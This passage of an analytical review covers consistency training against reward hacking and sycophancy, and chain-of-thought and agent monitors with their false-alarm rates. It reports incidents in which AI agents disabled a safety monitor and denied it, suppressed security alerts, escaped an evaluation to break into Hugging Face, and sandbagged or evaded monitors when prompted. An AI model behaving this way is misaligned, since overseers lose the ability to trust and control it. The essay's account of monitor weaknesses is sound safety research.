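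|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most confident sample | −2.8 (44%) | 0.0 (45%) | +2.2 (28%) | +4.2 (12%) |
| Ranked responses | −27.7 (80%) | +0.2 (38%) | −3.9 (61%) | −1.7 (42%) |
| Agreement across formats | −2.0 (44%) | −1.4 (74%) | +2.5 (36%) | +4.2 (20%) |
| Revised draft | −11.6 (80%) | −5.3 (76%) | +0.1 (48%) | +7.8 (24%) |
| Self-scored response | −1.5 (40%) | −1.9 (68%) | −2.7 (60%) | +6.0 (24%) |
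| BCT | −48.5 (95%) | −17.5 (95%) | −13.2 (70%) | +10.0 (35%) |
| ACT | −55.2 (100%) | −17.2 (95%) | +9.5 (30%) | +18.8 (10%) |
| Control | −7.1 (70%) | −0.8 (80%) | +1.2 (40%) | −0.7 (30%) |

With the largest models included, reward hacking fell in 63% of runs, emergent misalignment in 72%, spurious correlation in 50% and sycophancy in 25%. Africa and Mani prefer these shares to the averages because the effects varied widely between runs. For sycophancy, the five labelling methods had standard deviations of 12 to 17 points, far larger than their average effects. But a share below 50% doesn't prove that most runs got worse, because runs with no change are counted with those in which misbehaviour rose. After correction for 28 comparisons, six results remained statistically significant: the falls in reward hacking and emergent misalignment under BCT and ACT, and the low shares for sycophancy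 under ACT and the most confident sample.

The large BCT and ACT effects may partly reflect damage to the models. Average MMLU scores were 26% after BCT and 28% after ACT, where guessing gives 25%, compared with about 52% after the labelling methods. A model that can no longer write working code may also be unable to game a test, and one that can't calculate a common divisor can't correct a user who gets it wrong. Lost ability could therefore lower reward hacking and raise sycophancy at the same time. (The paper's tables of MMLU scores don't agree with one another, so this is a reason for caution and not a firm finding.)

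### When choosing the best response makes things worse

Africa and Mani also analysed methods that sample several responses and keep the one with the highest score. Let $\eta(s)$ be the probability that a response with score $s$ is a case of misbehaviour. If $S_{(k)}$ is the highest score among $k$ independent responses, the kept response is a case of misbehaviour with probability

$$P(\text{misbehaviour}) = \mathbb{E}\big[\eta(S_{(k)})\big]$$

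Sampling more responses raises the highest score. If $\eta$ increases with the score, keeping the highest-scoring response selects for misbehaviour, and the effect grows with $k$. If $\eta$ decreases with the score, selection reduces misbehaviour.

For example, suppose a model confirms users' mistakes in 60% of its responses, and half of its responses get a high score. In one case, 80% of the high-scoring responses and 40% of the low-scoring ones are sycophantic. With three samples, the chance that all of them score low is 1/8, so the kept response is sycophantic with probability $\tfrac{7}{8} \times 80\% + \tfrac{1}{8} \times 40\% = 75\%$. The other columns show what happens if the score has no link with sycophancy, or the opposite link:

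| Responses sampled | High scores more sycophantic | No link | High scores less sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 75% | 60% | 45% |
| 8 | 80% | 60% | 40% |

The score can be confidence, a judge's rating or anything else. A developer can estimate $\eta$ before training by scoring a batch of responses and checking how often the high-scoring ones misbehave. But the proposition describes only the responses that become labels, not what the model learns from them.

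In practice, the measured curves were mostly flat. Misbehaviour usually varied by less than 10 points between the lowest and highest scores, too little to explain a fall of 28 points. Africa and Mani also varied the number of samples for reward hacking in Llama 3.1 8B. With one sample, so that there was nothing to select, misbehaviour fell by 15–22% depending on the method. With 16 samples, it fell by only 7–10%. (These percentages are apparently relative to the starting rate.)

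They conclude that the main cause is training on self-generated labels, which are distributed differently from the model's ordinary responses. Results from the control support this for emergent misalignment and for much of the fall in reward hacking, which it reduced at least as much as three of the five labelling methods did. But on the models tested with both, ranked responses reduced reward hacking by 29 points more than the control did. For sycophancy, the control had almost no effect while four of the labelling methods raised the average, which suggests that selection or revision contributed. However, only one of the paired comparisons with the control was statistically significant, and only narrowly.

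The causal explanation is also incomplete, as Africa and Mani acknowledge. If the labels were plain random samples from the model, their distribution would match the model's own, and training on them would teach it nothing on average. The actual labels came from settings that favour likelier words, so their distribution differed somewhat from the model's, but Africa and Mani infer the importance of this difference from the other experiments.

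### Stable and brittle misbehaviour

Consistency training reduced reward hacking but increased sycophancy. Africa and Mani suggest that this is because it suppresses brittle behaviour, which changes when the prompt or the sampling changes, and strengthens stable behaviour. A model can hack a reward in many ways, and a trick that works on one task fails on another, whereas agreeing with the user works on every task. As evidence, they compared the labels that an 8-billion-parameter and a 70-billion-parameter model wrote for the same prompts. The labels differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy, where responses followed a fixed template of validation and praise.

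The comparison is suggestive, but it measures how much two models differ, not how stable one model is when its prompt changes. The sycophancy prompts were also all about one kind of arithmetic problem, which would make the responses more uniform regardless of why the model gave them.

The account is further complicated by results from the largest models, which have 70 billion parameters. Reward hacking rose in all ten runs, by an average of 23 points, while emergent misalignment fell in all ten, by an average of 22. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models hack rewards more coherently, which would make the behaviour stable. That is plausible, but if the same misbehaviour can be brittle in one model and stable in another, the idea can't predict anything unless developers measure stability in advance. The ten runs also came from only two models, each with one seed.

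### Why the sycophancy results disagree

Africa and Mani attribute the conflict with Irpan and colleagues' results to the reference behaviour. Irpan and colleagues started with ordinary models whose clean answers were mostly not sycophantic, so matching those answers was an improvement. The models that Africa and Mani prepared were already sycophantic, so their own answers could introduce sycophancy into the training data. The post *two more methods for consistency training and some new ways* notes that the method requires a reference for how the model should behave.

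This fits the labelling methods better than BCT and ACT. In the paper's own example, the clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, and the wrapped prompt adds a user's wrong answer. The clean prompt contains no opinion for the model to agree with, so a correct answer to it should have been a good reference. If BCT and ACT still raised sycophancy, the cause might be damage to the models' arithmetic or differences in how Africa and Mani implemented the methods. Their appendix describes a version of BCT that matches word probabilities over the shared end of the two prompts, whereas Chua and colleagues trained on whole responses.

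The preparation of the models also matters. Africa and Mani induced sycophancy with about 20 examples in which the user was right and the model said so. If the prompts for the new labels were similar, even perfectly accurate labels would have taught the model to keep agreeing. Across the five labelling methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the pretrained base version of Llama 3.1 8B but fell by 0.2 in the version trained to follow instructions. If these are the same runs as in the table, the base model accounts for nearly all of the average rise of 4.1 points, since 19.8 points spread over five models is about 4.0. The systems that Chua and colleagues and Irpan and colleagues improved had already been trained to follow instructions, which seems to protect against the rise.

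The studies also measured sycophancy differently. Chua and colleagues subtracted the rate at which the model chose the same wrong answer without a cue, which separates sycophancy from ignorance. Africa and Mani had GPT-4o judge whether the model agreed with the user or corrected the mistake, so a model that couldn't do the arithmetic might count as sycophantic. These differences make the negative results weak evidence that BCT or ACT would make a well-trained chatbot more sycophantic, though they don't show that the results are wrong.

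### Artificial misbehaviour as evidence

Deliberately misaligned models let researchers measure a known fault before and after training, which is hard to do with a commercial chatbot. But a habit learned from 20 examples, or even 3,000, may be easier to remove than one that developed over months of training on human ratings. Reward hacking could therefore have fallen partly because the fine-tuning that taught it was shallow, so that almost any further training might remove it. The control is compatible with this explanation, since it reduced reward hacking without enforcing consistency.

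The four faults are also visible in single responses, at least to someone who knows the right answer. Africa and Mani did not test scheming, in which a model pursues hidden goals while appearing to cooperate. They expect scheming to be coherent, and by their account consistency training would then tend to strengthen it, but the experiment gives no direct evidence either way. They recommend reducing stable faults such as sycophancy before consistency training, then testing for misbehaviour again at the scale at which the developer intends to use the model.

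## Using the scores as monitors

A monitor doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't strengthen a fault the way consistency training can. It also doesn't push the model toward a degenerate solution, as long as nobody trains the model on the monitor's output. But serious faults are rare, so most alarms can be false, and often the only evidence is text the model wrote itself.

### One monitor from start to finish

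Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Content Safety*, built a monitor that checks a chain of thought while the model is still writing it. Their definition of safe reasoning rules out contradictions and unsupported steps, along with pointless repetition and interference by an attacker. The monitor is an ordinary language model with a long prompt, and it works like this:

1. A program cuts the chain wherever the model leaves a blank line, and treats each piece as a step.
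2. As soon as a step is complete, the monitor reads it together with the problem and all the earlier steps.
3. The monitor compares the step with a list of nine error types. Its prompt restricts it to the newest step and tells it to ignore guesses and questions, such as "Maybe X is true".
4. It returns a yes/no verdict, the type of error, a confidence from 0 to 1, a quotation of the faulty words and a short explanation.
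5. If the verdict is "yes", the program stops the model.

Because the monitor rereads the earlier steps, it can detect that a total of £42 has become £43 ten lines later. Rereading also takes a lot of computation. To check a chain of 100 steps with 50 words each, the monitor processes about 250,000 words, or 50 times the length of the chain, unless the system can reuse its earlier computations.

The program acts on the monitoring model's verdict and ignores its confidence, so the threshold is the model's own cutoff between "yes" and "no". A developer who wanted fewer interruptions could require a confidence of at least 0.9, but would first have to check that more confident verdicts are more often right.

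Wang and colleagues tested the monitor on 450 faulty chains. (They describe these as 50 chains from each of six sources, which would make 300, but their results fit 50 chains for each of the nine error types.) The monitor gets credit only if it identifies the first faulty step. The table shows the percentage of chains in which it did so with Gemini 3 Flash as the monitor, with and without the list of error types in its prompt. It also shows the results for a process reward model trained on maths, for comparison. The examples are invented.

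| Error type | Example | Process reward model | Monitor without list | Monitor with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation | Works out the cost when the question asks for the change | 68 | 92 | 94 |
| Missing constraint | Overlooks a discount in the problem | 22 | 40 | 42 |
| Symbol mapping error | Takes £7 as the price of all six tickets | 52 | 78 | 76 |
| Logical fallacy | Infers that the largest city is the capital | 82 | 96 | 100 |
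| Calculation error | 6 × 7 = 43 | 70 | 92 | 92 |
| Inconsistency | Uses £42 in one step and £43 in another | 94 | 94 | 96 |
| Reasoning loop | Repeats a step without getting anywhere | 88 | 2 | 94 |
| Goal deviation | Starts to solve some other problem | 88 | 30 | 98 |
| Premature conclusion | States the change without any working | 48 | 44 | 92 |
| All | | 68 | 63 | 87 |

Nearly all of the list's apparent 24-point gain comes from loops, goal deviation and premature conclusions. When the model was not under attack, those three types together made up at most 1.7% of the errors on Omni-MATH, a set of hard maths problems. If each type were weighted by how often it occurred there, the monitor would score about 88% with the list and 85% without it. The list therefore mainly defends against attacks that derail a model or trap it in a loop.

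Missing constraints were by far the hardest errors to find. A model that overlooks a discount can still solve the rest of the problem correctly, with each step following from the one before, so the error can be found only by carefully comparing the solution with the question.

The monitor raised false alarms on two of 193 maths chains without errors (1.04%). With so few chains, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.1% and 3.7%. The process reward model's rate was 3.6%, and a language model prompted to look for hallucinations (invented facts) flagged 84% of the correct chains. The test didn't cover chains in which a model makes a mistake and then corrects it, and a monitor that stops the model at the mistake would prevent the correction.

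Wang and colleagues also tested the monitor on live attacks. One attack, which puts misleading worked examples in the prompt, succeeded against DeepSeek-V3.2 78% of the time without the monitor and never with it. But the monitor only stops responses and doesn't correct them, and one that stopped every response would also have blocked every attack.

Under the same attack, a response took only 4% longer with the monitor than without it. But Wang and colleagues measured delay only during attacks, when the monitor often saves time by stopping the model early, so this figure doesn't show how much it slows ordinary use. In one failed case, a model got stuck in a loop. Because it never left a blank line, the program treated the entire loop as one step, and the monitor reached its output limit while quoting it. The response took 50 seconds, compared with 42 without the monitor.

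### How many alarms are real

A low false-alarm rate can still produce mostly false alarms if the fault is rare. Suppose that 1 transcript in 1,000 is bad, and that a monitor catches 80% of the bad transcripts but also flags 5% of the good ones. These are the numbers for 100,000 transcripts:

| | Bad | Good |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | 100 | 99,900 |
| Alarms | 80 | 4,995 |

Only 80 of the 5,075 alarms are real, or about 1.6%, so a reviewer would have to open about 63 flagged transcripts to find a bad one. Catching every bad transcript would raise the share of real alarms only to 2%, while lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 44%.

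Checking each step separately multiplies the opportunities for a false alarm. If the monitor wrongly flags 1% of sound steps, and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags a sound chain of 100 steps is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

For a chain of ten steps, the chance of a false alarm is about 10%. To keep it at 1% for 100 steps, the monitor could flag only about one sound step in 10,000. In practice the errors may cluster, because a monitor that wrongly flags one step is likely to wrongly flag the next, and then fewer chains would get a false alarm. Even so, a rate measured on short chains is a poor guide to the rate on long ones. If the correct chains in Wang and colleagues' test had about ten steps each, a rate of 1.04% per chain would become about 10% for chains of 100 steps.

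Developers usually set the threshold by scoring a batch of good transcripts and choosing the value that flags an acceptable share of them. The actual share can be higher. In *A False Average*, Shiromani and Richter (2026) aimed for 5% false alarms with a monitor for reward hacking. Many transcripts had identical scores, so no threshold gave exactly 5%, and the one they used flagged 8.4% of the honest solutions. When they set the threshold on half of those solutions and tested it on the other half, the rate was 6.6%. At a rate of 8.4%, fewer than 1% of the alarms in the example above would be real.

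One threshold may also have to work for many kinds of fault. Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *OwlSight*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters to look for whatever behaviour a user describes in the prompt. *OwlSight* splits a long chain into overlapping windows, scores each one and averages the two highest scores, as a compromise between averaging all the scores and using only the highest.

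Yan and colleagues used one threshold for 11 categories of behaviour and measured performance by multiplying the share of positive cases caught by the share of negative cases passed. When the prompt described the behaviour in detail, the average result was 0.70, with categories ranging from 0.97 for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) to 0.18 for reward hacking. A monitor that classified about 84% of positive cases and 84% of negative cases correctly would score 0.70. If 1 transcript in 1,000 showed the behaviour, about 1 in 200 of that monitor's alarms would be correct.

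What to do after an alarm depends on how often alarms are false and how much harm a mistake would do. Asking the model to try again takes little compute, so it suits a noisy score, but a program that retries until a response passes also selects for errors that the monitor can't detect. If the monitor flags 63% of sound chains, a model that always reasons soundly will need 2.7 attempts on average to pass. Abstaining, by telling the user that the system has no reliable answer, makes sense for a drug dose but would be irritating in ordinary conversation. Stopping an agent halfway through a task can do harm, for instance by leaving a database half updated.

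Human review costs the most, so developers usually run another automated check first. Suppose a second monitor keeps 90% of the real alarms above and only 2% of the false ones. That leaves 72 real alarms and about 100 false ones, which a small team could handle. The calculation assumes the second monitor makes different mistakes from the first. If both read the same misleading transcript, the improvement could be much smaller.

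### Checking an agent's account against its log

Agents are models that run commands, edit files and use other software, and the system around them can log what they do. If an agent writes "I ran the tests and they all passed", a program can search the log for the test command and read its output. This is still a search for contradictions, but it now compares the model's claim with a record that the model did not write. The program can also use the log to find unsupported claims, as when an agent says that it checked the documentation but the log has no record of it.

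An incident at OpenAI shows what such a check could find. On 6 October 2026, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable public model, removed a safety monitor while copying some code and later denied having done so, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. A record of the edit would have contradicted the denial, even if everything else the agent wrote was consistent with it. Three days earlier, an agent running on another model had suppressed automatic security alerts because it took an instruction not to send Slack messages to cover them too. The log and the program that checks it therefore need to be somewhere the agent can't alter them.

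A monitor can often detect reward hacking from an agent's actions alone. Shiromani and Richter studied 1,095 reward hacks on command-line coding tasks and found that about 77% were recognisable from the commands and their output. For the other 23%, the monitor also needed the agent's reasoning. An overall catch rate can hide poor performance on this smaller group. A monitor that caught every hack in the first group but only a tenth of those in the second would still catch 79% overall. Shiromani and Richter recommend reporting results for the second group separately, because only those hacks require a monitor to read the reasoning.

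A log doesn't always show why an agent acted. If an agent describes each command and result accurately but gives a false reason for them, comparing its account with the log reveals no contradiction. In Shiromani and Richter's tests, only information from outside the transcript helped much in such cases. For example, a developer could separately test whether the finished program does what the user asked.

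### Asking the same question again

Where there is no log, a program can sample several answers and compare them. SelfCheckGPT, which Potsawee Manakul and colleagues introduced in 2023, scores each sentence of a response by how strongly other responses to the same prompt contradict or fail to support it. To compute semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues proposed in the same year, a program groups the sampled answers by meaning, so that "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" count as one answer. The simplest version uses the same entropy formula that *Chain-of-Thought as a Lens* applied to NLI labels, with each group's share of the samples as its probability. If all ten answers are "Canberra", the entropy is zero. If six are "Canberra" and four are "Sydney", it is 0.97 bits, close to the maximum for two groups, and the program can warn the user.

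It is also zero if all ten are "Sydney". These detectors find errors that vary from sample to sample, such as a date that the model makes up each time. They miss a misconception that comes from the weights, because each sample repeats it. Even if the model makes an error 90% of the time, five samples will all contain it 59% of the time, and the program will then report complete agreement.

Two methods from 2025 try to get more information from such cases. *Semantic Energy* uses the raw scores that a model computes before converting them into probabilities, which can differ even when all the sampled answers agree. *Verify when Uncertain* compares the model's answers with those of a second model when repeated sampling is inconclusive. The second model helps if it has learned different things, but two models trained on much the same internet text may reproduce the same popular misconception.

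Detectors of false claims are also a poor substitute for a transition score. In Wang and colleagues' 2026 test, the hallucination checker flagged 84% of the correct chains and found the first faulty step in only 36% of the bad ones. It checked each step's factual consistency, but many of the faults were in the logic.

### Monitors in service

No major developer appears to have published a contradiction score or a transition score for a deployed system. The nearest equivalent is OpenAI's monitor, which reads the model's reasoning but looks for behaviour such as unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. Its design shows how a company handles cost and false alarms.

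OpenAI expanded the monitor after its agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described classifiers that check the activations at every word fragment the model generates. These pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and reasoning. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

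By late October the system had four automated layers, according to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026): activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. OpenAI sets the probes to catch as much as possible and accepts the resulting false alarms, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. Internal coding agents and the most important reinforcement learning runs skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer, which runs at the end of each turn. The investigative agent can read the agent's full history and run code to reconstruct what happened. For sensitive work, the automated investigation checks the agent's account in the transcript against an outside record, the network logs, according to *OpenAI* on the Spanish-language news site Diario TI.

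The reviewer also receives a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag. If the probes missed 20 bad transcripts, this sample would contain one of them on average. OpenAI can use the sample to estimate how much the probes miss, but it won't catch most of those cases.

OpenAI replayed the recorded July incident with the new monitors running. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This test was fairly easy because OpenAI had designed the expanded system with that incident in mind. Diario TI notes that no independent validation has appeared. A real case in September is better evidence. A model in training reached the internet through a misconfigured network service,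 the monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alarm three minutes later.

The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that outside reviewers found gaps in the monitor as it stood in July and hadn't verified OpenAI's fixes when they published their summary. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that monitoring covered its most advanced models in most internal and external settings. None of these accounts gives the share of alarms that are real, which readers would need to compare the system with the calculations above.

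### Training on the score that you monitor

Training a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning can make the reasoning less informative, as OpenAI researchers reported in *CoT Monitoring* (2025). Developers will be tempted to do this when they find the same fault in thousands of transcripts. The consistency rewards of Wu and colleagues and others carry this risk because they grade the chain of thought directly. After such training, a low rate of contradictions is weaker evidence than before, because the model may have learned to avoid whatever the judge detects.

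OpenAI's policy is to keep automated graders from scoring chains of thought during reinforcement learning, but this has proved difficult. While training some recent models, it accidentally showed the reasoning to graders that determined part of the reward. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences. Anthropic made a similar mistake with Claude Mythos, exposing about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* adds that the error affected two earlier models and went unnoticed for a long time.

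A monitor can influence training even if its score never enters the reward. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says the company tracks misalignment flags during reinforcement learning and uses them to decide whether to continue or change a run. Suppose a developer trains 100 versions of a model. Ninety behave well, eight misbehave in ways the monitor detects, and two misbehave in ways it doesn't. Rejecting the eight cuts the share of bad versions from 10% to about 2% (two out of 92), but the monitor can't find the two that remain. A reward based on the same score would be riskier, because it could make some of the eight detectable versions undetectable.

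Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can detect properties such as deception from a model's reasoning and actions. It can also fall from one model to the next. In 2025, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning at the scale of the time did not seem to reduce it meaningfully. Another OpenAI study, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, describes the models' lack of control over their reasoning text as reassuring.

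GPT-6 Astra made both findings look less certain. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. The model's system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease "substantial".

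OpenAI stresses that most of this evidence comes from tests in which it told the model to evade the monitors, and that it found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text. It also reports that Astra violates restrictions less often than Sol did, and received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks. But it is hard to tell how much of that drop comes from better behaviour and how much from monitors missing more incidents. If a monitor caught 80 of 100 incidents with the old model and 40 of 100 with the new one, the number of flags would halve without any improvement in behaviour. Missed incidents are unlikely to be the full explanation, because OpenAI's other alignment tests also favour Astra. Still, the company concludes that it needs ways to audit a model that don't rely on its chain of thought.

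Astra uses looped Transformers, which run activations through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation without producing text. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

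Other researchers argue that training can make reasoning easier to monitor. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, first examine how to measure success. The usual test adds something to a prompt, such as a hint, and asks whether a monitor can detect its influence in the chain of thought. But a model may have given the same answer without the hint. Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be how often the model gives the answer without and with the hint, and let $R = (p_1 - p_0)/p_1$. If the monitor detects the hint's influence in a share $d$ of the responses that gave the answer with the hint present, then the share $r$ that it detects of the answers the hint really caused must satisfy

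$$\max\left\{0,\ \frac{d + R - 1}{R}\right\} \le r \le \min\left\{1,\ \frac{d}{R}\right\}$$

For example, suppose a hint raises the rate of a particular wrong answer from 20% to 50%, so $R = 0.6$, and the monitor detects the hint's influence in 60% of those answers. The monitor may have caught every answer that the hint caused, or only a third of them. A standard metric reports the upper limit, so it would give this monitor a perfect score.

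Fu and colleagues then trained models in three ways. In the first, a frozen copy of the model received extra instructions to describe how the added material affected it, and the model learned to write such descriptions without the instructions. In the second, the copy gave feedback on the model's responses. The third was reinforcement learning with judge models that scored both the reasoning and the answer. OpenAI tries to avoid this kind of grading.

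All three generally improved monitorability on 12 kinds of test, whether the score was based on the upper or the lower limit. In one case, though, the score based on the upper limit rose by 12 points while the one based on the lower limit fell by 6. Fu and colleagues caution that even a rise in both scores doesn't prove that a monitor now detects more of the answers that the added material caused.

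Their reward encourages a model to disclose an influence, whereas an ordinary penalty on suspicious reasoning encourages it to leave the influence out. They tested the models with several monitors on tasks from a separate benchmark, so the improvement doesn't come only from learning what the training judge rewards. But the researchers knew what they had added to each prompt and could reward the model for mentioning it. A developer can't write the same reward for an influence that nobody has identified, and would still need a monitor that wasn't used in training to look for one.
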